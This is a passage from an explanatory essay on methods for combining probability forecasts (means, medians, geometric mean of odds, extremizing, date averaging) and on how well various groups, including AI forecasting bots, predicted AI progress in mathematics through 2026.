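The geometric mean of odds takes a little more work. The odds of an event are *o* = *p* / (1 − *p*), so a probability of 80% means odds of 4 and one of 10% means odds of 1/9. Multiply everyone's odds together, take the *n*th root, and turn the result back into a probability:

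*O* = (*o*₁ × *o*₂ × … × *o*ₙ)^(1/*n*), and the combined probability is *O* / (1 + *O*)

This is the same as averaging the logarithms of the odds.

Extremizing is an adjustment made after combining. It moves the combined probability further from 50%, usually by multiplying the log odds by a factor *a* greater than 1:

extremized probability = *O*^*a* / (1 + *O*^*a*)

In this example, five people give an event probabilities of 2%, 5%, 10%, 40% and 80%. The table shows the combined forecast from each formula, with *a* = 1.5 in the last row, and its Brier score for each outcome (lower is better).

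| Method | Combined forecast | Brier score if it happens | Brier score if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 27% | 0.527 | 0.075 |
| Median | 10% | 0.810 | 0.010 |
| Geometric mean of odds | 17% | 0.695 | 0.028 |
| Geometric mean, extremized | 8% | 0.843 | 0.007 |

The methods differ in how much one extreme forecast changes the result. If the most sceptical person says 0.1% instead of 2%, the median stays at 10% and the mean barely moves, from 27.4% to 27.0%. The geometric mean of odds falls from 17% to 10%, because the sceptic's odds are now about twenty times lower. Adamczewski finds this theoretically appealing, but only if people who give such extreme numbers mean them. Someone who types 0.1% just to say "very unlikely" would have far too much influence.

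The mean forecast's Brier score is never worse than the average of the individual scores. Whether or not the event occurs, the mean's score equals that average minus the variance of the forecasts, so the mean gains most when people disagree most. If the event in the example occurs, the five people score 0.615 on average, the variance is 0.088, and the mean scores 0.527.

When forecasts are skewed, the combined forecast depends on the method used. LEAP's median expert gave a 20% chance of an AI contribution to a Millennium Prize Problem by 2030. The forecasts spread much further above that figure than below it, so the mean would almost certainly have been higher.

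### When should a crowd be more confident than its members?

Extremizing, which moves a combined forecast further from 50%, makes sense when forecasters have different evidence. Suppose an event starts at even odds, and two people each find a separate piece of evidence that raises its probability to 70%. Neither knows what the other has found. Averaging their forecasts gives 70%, but someone with both pieces of evidence would multiply the odds, 7/3 × 7/3, and reach 84%. Doubling the log odds of the average gives the same answer. If both people had read the same newspaper article, however, 70% would already be right and any extremizing would overshoot.

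*Combining Probability Forecasts and Understanding Probability Extremizing through Information Diversity* (2015) analyses an average very similar to the geometric mean of odds. It proves that, when forecasters have different information, moving that average slightly closer to 0 or 1, whichever is nearer, is more likely to improve it than to worsen it. This partly explains why forecasts adjusted this way, known as extremized forecasts, have done well on large sets of real questions. The paper also shows that some sets of forecasts need the opposite adjustment.

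In the five-person example, extremizing lowers the forecast from 17% to 8%. This improves the Brier score by 0.021 if the event doesn't happen and worsens it by 0.148, about seven times as much, if it does. Extremizing therefore improves the expected score only if the event's true chance is below about 12%. Because it always moves the forecast further from 50%, it increases the error when the crowd is on the wrong side of 50%.

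The result also depends on which probability the average is pushed away from. *Combining and Extremizing Real-Valued Forecasts* (2015) gives the example of a region where it rains on 20% of days and the average forecast for tomorrow is 30%. The usual rule pushes forecasts away from 50%, so it would lower the 30%. But the forecasters are above the normal rate, evidently because they have seen signs of rain, so combining their evidence should raise the figure. If two of them each moved from 20% to 30% on independent evidence, someone with both sets of evidence would say 42%. Doubling the log odds of the 30% average in the usual way would give 16%.

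Forecasts about famous open problems have the same difficulty. Mathematicians have solved one Millennium problem in 25 years, which implies about a 19% chance of another solution by the end of 2030. With a factor of 1.5, extremizing the LEAP median of 20% away from 50% would lower it to 11%, but extremizing it away from 19% would leave it at about 20%. The method in the 2015 paper estimates the starting rate from many similar questions with known answers, and no such collection exists for problems solved once in a generation.

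Some forecasters may also have exaggerated their forecasts before the organiser extremizes them. *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms* (2021) describes a scoring system that averages each person's Brier score over the time a question is open. Suppose an event has a 60% chance of happening in the first half of that period and no chance afterwards. If it happens, the question closes early and only the first half counts. If it doesn't, the forecaster can report 0% for the second half, which halves their average score for the whole period. A forecaster who believes 60% therefore gets the best expected score by reporting 75% in the first half. An organiser who extremized that 75% would exaggerate it further.

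The case for extremizing forecasts about AI and mathematics seems weak. It depends on forecasters having different evidence, and most forecasters outside the AI companies saw the same benchmark scores and announcements. The companies' own researchers did have separate evidence, but they made up only a small part of the surveys.

### Averaging dates

Date forecasts add another choice, because each person gives a curve of probabilities over time. An organiser can pick a year and average the probabilities people give for it, or pick a probability and average the years when each person's forecast reaches it. On a graph with years along the bottom, these are vertical and horizontal averaging.

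Suppose Ana expects a proof around 2030 and Ben around 2060, and each has a bell-shaped forecast.

| | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 2028 | 2030 | 2032 |
| Ben | 2050 | 2060 | 2070 |
| Averaging their years | 2039 | 2045 | 2051 |
| Averaging their probabilities | 2029 | 2035 | 2067 |

Averaging the years gives an 80% chance that the proof arrives between 2039 and 2051. Ana thinks it will have arrived long before then, and Ben gives that period only about a 12% chance, so most of the combined probability falls in a period that both consider unlikely. Averaging the probabilities keeps both views, with one peak around 2030, another around 2060 and almost no probability between them. But the median of 2035 means very little, because the combined probability that the proof has arrived stays within two percentage points of 50% from 2034 to 2045. A slight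 change in either person's forecast could move the median by a decade.

Averaging years makes more sense if Ana and Ben agree on how AI will develop and their forecasts differ only through guesswork. If they disagree about whether current methods can work at all, the average year is a poor summary of their views.

Averaging years also fails if a few people give enormous numbers. In 2023, AI Impacts asked how many years it would take for the chance of automating every occupation to reach 50%. The median answer was 70 years and the mean was about 784,000. Horizontal averaging of survey answers therefore usually means taking the median.

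### How ESPAI draws its curve

Each ESPAI respondent gives three points, such as a 10% chance within 5 years, 50% within 20 and 90% within 50. To get a probability for every other year, Grace and colleagues fit a gamma distribution to each person's points. This gives a curve that rises from zero towards 100%, with a shape set by two adjustable numbers. They choose the two numbers that minimise the squared gaps between the curve and the three points. They then average all respondents' probabilities for each year.

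A gamma curve has two adjustable numbers, so it can pass through two points exactly but generally not through three. Adamczewski found that when the three points are hard to fit, the fitted curve tends to match two of them and miss the 10% or 90% one. One respondent had given an event a 90% chance within 150 years, and the fitted curve gave it 99.98%, which cut the respondent's remaining doubt from 10% to 0.02%. Gamma curves also have to reach 100% eventually, so they can't represent a respondent who thinks there is a 30% chance that AI will never do the task.

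These faults matter little for the combined forecast. Adamczewski replaced the gamma curves with ones that pass through all three points, and separately changed how the computer measured the gaps. The combined curve hardly changed, even though more than 15% of the original individual fits had been extremely poor.

He also tried taking the median probability in each year instead of the mean, which had a larger effect. For all six milestones he tested, the median curve starts lower than the mean curve and finishes higher. In the early years, a few enthusiasts raise the mean while most people are near zero, and in the late years a few sceptics lower it. He could not use the geometric mean of odds because so many people's curves were close to 0% or 100% in any given year that the combined forecast jumped to one extreme or the other.

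The headline result changed most when Adamczewski pooled the answers to the survey's separate questions about tasks and occupations, with equal weight. He pooled them because he considers the two questions to be versions of the same one.

| Forecast | 20% chance by | 50% chance by | 80% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original method, tasks | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| Original method, occupations | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
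| Adamczewski, both together | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

The 2110 median for occupations comes from his reanalysis; the published figure is 2116. The combined forecast moves 26 years, from 2047 to 2073, even though no respondent changed an answer. Nearly all of that shift comes from including the occupations question, since his methods give very similar median years to the original ones when he keeps the two questions separate. The choice between mean and median matters mainly at the ends of the distribution. With the mean, the chance of automating all occupations doesn't reach 80% until 2843, because a large minority of respondents think it will take centuries, if it happens at all.

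Pooling the two questions is debatable, because a reader may prefer to know that respondents gave incompatible answers. Adamczewski pools them because papers citing the 2023 survey tended to report only the earlier forecast, the one for tasks. Of the 20 he checked, seven reported at least one of the two forecasts. Six of those gave only the earlier one, and none gave only the later one. He has moderate confidence that pooling is an improvement and very low confidence that the median is better than the mean.

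*Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), which analyses a separate 2019 survey of machine-learning researchers, also fitted gamma curves, but used the median of each parameter across respondents to draw a single curve. This curve rose more steeply than an average of the respondents' probabilities would have. The paper defends the method as less sensitive to outliers, but a steep curve can make a divided group appear to agree.

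Readers of the published ESPAI graphs could easily get that impression too. The shaded band around the average curve is a 95% confidence interval for the average itself, and it is narrow because thousands of people replied. A band containing 95% of the individual curves would cover almost the whole graph. Adamczewski therefore recommends showing the middle half of respondents and quoting two dates instead of one. For example, the middle half put the chance that machines will be able to do all tasks or occupations by 2048 anywhere from 1% to 60%.

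His reanalysis leaves out the mathematical tasks, but the same pattern would probably apply. With medians, the 2050 date for solving a famous open problem would have stayed about the same, and the probability of a solution by 2026 would have been even lower. AI Impacts announced the reanalysis in December 2024 and planned to use the new code in later rounds. If any settings changed, the method could explain part of the four-year difference between the 2023 and December 2024 medians for the open problem.

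### Doubt within experts and disagreement between them

LEAP's organisers also fit curves, but use them to separate two kinds of uncertainty. On numerical questions, Murphy and colleagues fit a distribution to each expert's three quantiles, then average these into what they call a pooled distribution. For quantities with a floor and a ceiling, such as a FrontierMath score, they use a beta distribution, which stays within those limits. They use a gamma distribution for quantities with only one limit.

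The variance of the pooled distribution, a measure of its total spread, then splits into two parts:

total variance = average of the experts' own variances + variance of the experts' means

The variance within forecasters is large when individual experts are unsure, and the variance between them is large when their central forecasts are far apart. For Ana and Ben, about 12% of the total variance is within forecasters and 88% is between them, because each is fairly confident and they disagree by 30 years.

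Across all the LEAP questions that allowed such ranges, 49% of the variance came from each forecaster's own uncertainty and 51% from disagreement among forecasters. A policymaker who relied on one typical expert's range would therefore miss about half of the panel's total variance. These figures include FrontierMath but not the Millennium question, for which experts gave a single probability for each deadline.

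The proportions also change with the forecast horizon. In forecasts of the share of American working hours in which people use generative AI, experts' individual uncertainty accounted for 65% of the variation for 2025 but only 53% for 2030. Experts were individually less sure about 2030, but the disagreement between their central forecasts grew even faster.

The percentages depend on guesses about the tails. An expert who gives a 25th and a 75th percentile leaves half of the probability outside that range, and the choice of curve determines how far that probability extends. A fatter-tailed curve would raise the share of uncertainty that lies within individual forecasts rather than between forecasters.

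Murphy and colleagues warn that the pooled distribution may not be the most accurate way to combine forecasts. They cite Ranjan and Gneiting (2010), who showed that averaging well-calibrated forecasts in this way produces a miscalibrated one. In the example of the two people with separate evidence, events with an average forecast of 70% would happen 84% of the time. The panel's headline figures are medians of the experts' own medians, so they don't show how widely the experts' forecasts varied. The FrontierMath forecast for 2030 was 75%, for example, but almost a quarter of the experts expected at least 90%.

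### Does combining improve accuracy?

In the XPT, taking the median of participants' forecasts improved accuracy by roughly one standard deviation over individual performance, the Forecasting Research Institute reports. If accuracy followed a bell curve, that would be like moving from the middle of the group to about the 84th percentile. The most and least accurate of the XPT's groups differed by only 0.18 standard deviations, so combining forecasts mattered far more than which group they came from.

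Despite that gain, the medians showed only weak signs of beating a simple forecast that nothing would change, and no signs of beating one that extended the current trend. Individual participants failed to beat either. Many of the 38 questions concerned slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that didn't happen, which favours simple methods.

An earlier forecasting competition run by IARPA, an American intelligence research agency, is often cited as stronger evidence. *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms* quotes Good Judgment, the company that grew out of the winning team, as saying that the median of its superforecasters was 35% to 72% more accurate than any rival research team. The comparison doesn't separate the benefit of combining forecasts from the benefit of selecting excellent forecasters.

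Metaculus tournaments in which AI forecasting bots answer the same questions as ten professional forecasters separate the two better. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that a team of the ten best bots scored −0.26 against the professionals, which is practically level, while a team of all 274 bots scored −12.08. On a yes-or-no question, the score is 100 times the natural logarithm of the probability the bots gave to what happened divided by the probability the professionals gave to it. A score of −12.08 means the large team gave the actual outcomes about 89% as much probability as the professionals did.

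Wilson's *Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone* had reported the same result for 173 bots in the spring tournament. The best bot alone scored −4.51. Teams of two to ten bots scored around −2, too close together to rank, and larger teams did steadily worse until the score levelled off at about 50 bots. Metaculus chose the team members by their results on other questions, so the small teams' advantage doesn't come only from picking the winners afterwards.

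Simple arithmetic explains why a bigger team helps so little. If every forecaster is equally accurate, with a typical error of *σ*, and any two forecasters' errors have a correlation of *ρ*, the typical error of their average is:

*σ* × √(*ρ* + (1 − *ρ*)/*n*)

If the forecasters' errors were unrelated, going from 10 forecasters to 274 would cut the error from 0.32*σ* to 0.06*σ*. If the errors had a correlation of 0.5, it would fall only from 0.74*σ* to 0.71*σ*. Many bots run on the same few language models, so their errors are probably strongly correlated. The small gain from adding 264 more bots would then easily be outweighed if they were less accurate than the first ten.

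Choosing the best forecasters requires a record on similar questions. Metaculus could select them using hundreds of short-term questions, but there was almost no comparable record for mathematical milestones. The XPT's superforecasters had qualified through their record on geopolitics, and they gave AI the lowest chance of winning IMO gold.

### The error that stays

The formula with *ρ* applies to errors that are sometimes too high and sometimes too low. Averaging does not remove a bias that all the forecasters share. In 2022, for example, the XPT's superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of IMO gold by 2025, Christiano gave it 8%, the XPT's experts 8.6% and Yudkowsky 16%. If each counts as one forecast, the mean is 8.7%, the median is 8.3% and the geometric mean of odds is 7.2%. Extremizing the geometric mean by a factor of 1.5 gives 2.1%, which is lower than any of the four forecasts.

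The mean's guarantee still holds, but averaging helps only slightly here. The four forecasts have an average Brier score of 0.835, and their mean scores 0.833. In the example with five people, whose forecasts ranged from 2% to 80%, combining improved the score by 0.088. The IMO forecasters shared a mistaken view and disagreed too little for their errors to cancel.

Todd found that nearly every group had expected too little AI progress over the 18 months to October 2026, including the experts, the superforecasters and himself. Pooling all their forecasts would also have given one that was too slow. An organiser who knew about this bias could correct for it by moving every date earlier, but the bias is hard to detect in advance. When Rethink Priorities scored the 2016 survey in early 2023, moving the experts' dates earlier by a factor of 1.5 would have made the experts' score worse.

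## Why were most forecasts too late, and whose came closest?

AI company leaders seem to have come closest, according to Todd's October 2026 scoring of 18 months of AI forecasts. They were slightly too early, and almost everyone else was too late. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress most, while AI experts did better but still expected too little. The most convincing explanation is that forecasters expected the rapid progress since 2024 to slow down. Forecasts for famous problems also relied too heavily on how rarely people had solved such problems.

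### How the groups compare

Todd's rule of thumb is that what company leaders said would happen in six months took between six and 18 months. Hassabis's prediction about the Millennium problems fits the rule well, since he said 12 to 18 months and it took 20.

Company leaders have an advantage in forecasting because they can see models that outsiders can't. They also have commercial reasons to promise rapid progress, and someone who always predicts it will look accurate when progress is rapid.

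The ranking covers measures such as revenue as well as mathematics. It holds better for benchmarks than for famous problems, where LEAP's three groups gave similar forecasts.

*AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI advances extremely fast, also did well. Todd cites an estimate that events have moved 70% to 90% as quickly as it described. But it had the largest AI company earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion.

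Todd's own forecasts were better than most but still too slow. When he joined the LEAP panel in August 2025, he predicted a FrontierMath score of 32% by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030. Models had reached 94% by September 2026, more than three years ahead of that schedule. Of his five formal forecasts, three look likely to fall within his ranges, and the other two were much too low.

He calls his forecast of a 7% chance of a Millennium solution by December 2027 "woefully off", and it was wrong as an estimate of what AI could do. But if LEAP's organisers apply the Clay Institute's two-year wait strictly, the question will resolve to "no" and his forecast will get an excellent Brier score of 0.005.

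### Four possible causes

Todd gives two main reasons for his early mistakes. In early 2025 he couldn't tell whether the faster progress that began in 2024 would last or slow to the earlier trend, so his forecasts often fell halfway between the two. He also underestimated how significant a small rise in a low benchmark score can be. Other forecasters blamed their sense of how hard mathematics is, and many relied on historical base rates.

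The difficulty of the milestones for humans predicted their order fairly well, but not the time between them. AI passed 50% on school competition problems in 2022, won IMO gold in 2025 and solved a Millennium problem, Navier–Stokes, in 2026, which is the order most mathematicians would have expected. The researchers surveyed in 2023 forecast a gap of at least 17 years between matching the best Putnam entrants and solving a famous open problem, but AI went from IMO gold to Navier–Stokes in 14 months.

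Base rates best explain the Millennium forecasts, since the median expert's 20% for 2030 was almost exactly what one solution every 25 years implies. Base rates can't explain the low forecasts for FrontierMath, where the relevant history was progress on other benchmarks. Models had already gone from 6.9% to 50.3% on MATH in about a year, and a forecaster who gave that history more weight would have expected faster progress.

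The FrontierMath forecasts are also a simple test of whether people were extending a straight line. When LEAP's panel first answered the question in mid-2025, the best score had risen from 2% to 19% in about seven months. A straight line through those two scores reaches 63% by the end of 2026, which is almost twice Todd's forecast and would have been a much better estimate.

He and the rest of the panel must have expected progress to slow, which fits Todd's explanation that he expected a partial return to the older trend. They had some reason to expect this, because the best score seemed to have stalled after OpenAI announced o3.

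### What an extrapolation would have given

Extrapolating in a straight line is still a poor way to forecast benchmark scores. Todd points out that when progress is steady on a logarithmic scale, a rise from 2% to 4% is as large as one from 10% to 20%. He had been treating the rise from 2% to 4% more like one from 10% to 12%.

A score that keeps doubling would eventually pass 100%, so extrapolating the odds of a correct answer makes more sense. Each rise in Todd's example multiplies those odds by slightly more than two. A straight line in log odds means that the odds grow by the same factor every month, so the score follows an S-shaped curve and levels off as it approaches 100%.

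Suppose a forecaster at the end of 2025 wanted to predict the best FrontierMath score for September 2026. The score had risen from 2% in November 2024 to 40.7% in December 2025, or 38.7 points in 13 months. Nine more months at that rate would add about 27 points, for a forecast of 67%.

Expressed as odds, the score rose from 0.020 to 0.686 in 13 months, a factor of about 34. At the same rate, the odds should grow by a further factor of 34^(9/13), or about 11.4, in nine more months. That gives odds of 7.8, or a score of 89%.

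The forecaster could instead have started from o3, which scored 24% in December 2024 according to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*. The odds had only about doubled over the next 12 months, and the same method predicts 55%. A straight line from o3 predicts 53%, so the choice of method hardly matters with that starting point.

| Starting score | Straight line | Log odds |
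|---|---|---|
| 2% at launch | 67% | 89% |
| 24% after o3 | 53% | 55% |
| 2% at launch, adjusted for faulty problems | 101% | 96% |
| 24% after o3, adjusted for faulty problems | 80% | 77% |

The actual score was 94%. Changing the starting point moves the log-odds forecast by more than 30 points, while changing the method, with unadjusted scores, moves the forecast by just over 20 points at most.

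The last two rows adjust for the repairs to the benchmark by raising each early score by 50%, on the assumption that a third of the problems were impossible throughout. Even the cautious forecast from o3 then comes within 20 points of the result. This assumption is extreme, but the repairs could explain much of the apparent sudden acceleration in 2026.

The 89% forecast is also less impressive than it looks. The launch score of 2% came from a single preliminary trial, and small changes in a score that low shift its log odds a lot. A launch score of 1% would have led to a forecast of 93%, and one of 4% to a forecast of 83%. There is also no strong reason to think a careful forecaster would have preferred the launch score to o3's. The launch score came from older models that did not reason at length before answering, and it would have been sensible to treat o3 as the start of a new trend.

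### Forecasts that were too early

People who answered the AI Digest survey after OpenAI announced o3 generally overestimated FrontierMath scores for 2025. One forecaster, who had registered predictions on the blog Planned Obsolescence a week before the announcement, also somewhat overestimated benchmark scores but greatly underestimated AI companies' revenue.

Two bolder predictions about mathematics did not come true. *2025 in AI predictions* records that Aidan McLau gave a 60% chance that one of OpenAI's o-series models would solve a Millennium problem in 2025. Victor Taelin offered to bet up to $100,000 that, by the end of that year, his company's AI would be able to prove theorems in a proof assistant as well as he could. Gary Marcus, who was wrong about Schmidt's forecast, correctly predicted that no single AI system would do more than four of a set list of difficult tasks by the end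 of 2025.

These failures are easy to forget now because anyone who predicted a solved Millennium problem will be quoted for years, while few people keep a list of the deadlines that passed without one. A fair comparison would have to include every optimist who named an earlier date, and nobody has compiled a list of them.

The successes are also closely related. If the errors on any two milestones have a correlation of 0.8, averaging over five milestones is no more informative than averaging over 1.2 unrelated ones. Todd's 18 months may therefore contain only one large surprise that appeared in many places at once.

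AI progress in programming also surprised forecasters. In late 2025 LEAP's median expert predicted that the best score on a set of hard programming problems would be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed, according to Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*. But the set contained only 15 problems, and a reader of the article pointed out that GPT-5.2 had solved five, only two more than earlier models had solved between them.

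### Superforecasters and simple rules

Superforecasters did poorly on AI, and Todd's ranking puts them at the bottom with the public. But over all the XPT's resolved questions, which covered a wider range of subjects, the Forecasting Research Institute found no statistically significant difference in accuracy between superforecasters and experts. A sample of educated members of the public did far worse, scoring 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, which is like the gap between the 50th and 3rd percentiles.

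Individual participants were still less accurate than the two simple rules, one that predicts no change and one that extends the current trend. On mathematics alone, the no-change rule would have been very inaccurate. In October 2022 it would have predicted that the best MATH score would stay at 50.3%, but by January 2025 the score was 94.8%. It would also have given AI no chance of IMO gold.

Extending the trend would have been much more accurate. MATH scores had risen about 43 points in the ten months before July 2022, and a straight line at that rate reaches 100% in mid-2023. Scores rose more slowly than that, but a forecast of 100% for January 2025 would have been off by about five points.

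However, a trend rule needs a measured trend. It could not have predicted when AI would first solve a Millennium problem, because AI had solved none and there was no partial score to extend. For such events, forecasters had to use either the record of human mathematicians or a judgement about AI in general.

### A million settled forecasts

The largest study of forecasting platforms found an error in the opposite direction. A team led by Michael Gilead at Tel Aviv University analysed 1,014,122 forecasts from Polymarket, Kalshi, Manifold and Metaculus, covering ten years and 12 subject areas, and published the results in *PNAS* in October 2026. Overall, the platforms were very well calibrated. But NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские ученые попробовали ответить на вопрос* (2026) reports that the platforms' probabilities were too high for events in technology, military conflict and international relations,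 and too low for elections.

An overestimate here means that, for example, fewer than 30% of the technology events given a 30% chance happened. Correcting for this pattern would have lowered the forecasts for AI and mathematics, making most of them worse.

The two findings are compatible because technology is a broad category. Many of its questions are probably about whether a company will release a product or reach a target by a deadline, and companies often miss such deadlines. Questions about mathematical AI are too few to affect the average. Even 1,000 would make up only 0.1% of the sample.

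An earlier version of the paper, *The knowability of the future*, found that the forecasts were well calibrated even when little information was available. According to NEWSru.co.il, the published results show good calibration after only a quarter of a contract's life. Forecasts improve after that mainly because participants get better at telling which events will happen.

In *Prediction Markets Are Accurate* (2026), the economist Alex Tabarrok wrote that events given a probability of *p*% happen about *p*% of the time and added, "Can't beat that." This is good evidence for trusting a typical market price, but much weaker evidence about a small group of unusual questions. A platform can be right on average over a million forecasts and still be badly wrong about all the ones that depend on the pace of AI.

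### Did AI forecasters see it coming?

By the summer of 2026, AI systems were forecasting about as well as the best human forecasters on many questions. The Forecasting Research Institute compares the two on ForecastBench, a benchmark that takes half its questions from forecasting platforms and half from databases of figures such as share prices. In July, the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The best system came from the company Cassi AI. If it and the superforecasters were equally accurate, chance alone would produce a gap at least as large as the observed one 41% of the time.

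Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' predictions, disputed the comparison. Its *Not So Fast* objects that the superforecasters made their predictions in July 2024, mostly alone and with little chance to update them. The institute uses a statistical method to compare those predictions with newer ones and acknowledges that the method becomes less reliable over time.

Another weakness is that the AI systems' instructions for the platform questions include the market's price from ten days before the forecast is due, according to *The copier line*. A system could therefore do well by copying that price, if it is already a good forecast.

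Metaculus's tournaments use current human forecasts, and they also suggest that the gap has nearly closed. Wilson reports that a team of the best bots trailed the professionals by 20 points per question in the second quarter of 2025 but was practically level with them in 2026. Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that AI agents held five of the top ten places in the separate Metaculus Cup in August 2026. A year earlier, de Neufville had thought language models couldn't compete with the best human forecasters. The models' success on open mathematical problems helped change his mind.

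This skill apparently did not extend to predicting the mathematical results. Alexander (2026) reports in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that in the summer of 2026, the best human and AI forecasters gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium problem that year. OpenAI published its Navier–Stokes proof in September. Alexander calls AI an anomaly among forecasting subjects because the best forecasters underestimate its progress every year, though some experts he consulted don't think there is a problem.

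The 5% was barely above the historical rate of one solution every 25 years, which implies about a 4% chance of at least one in a given year. De Neufville thinks AI forecasters have a great advantage because they can ground almost every part of a forecast in base rates and detailed analysis. This probably helps on most subjects, but here it may have led them to the same mistake that people made.

Asking several AI systems instead of one might not have helped much. Spiro (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 resolved questions and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors. With errors that similar, averaging the three models' forecasts would reduce the typical error by only about 8%. These models were older than those forecasting in 2026, and newer systems that search for different evidence may make less correlated errors.
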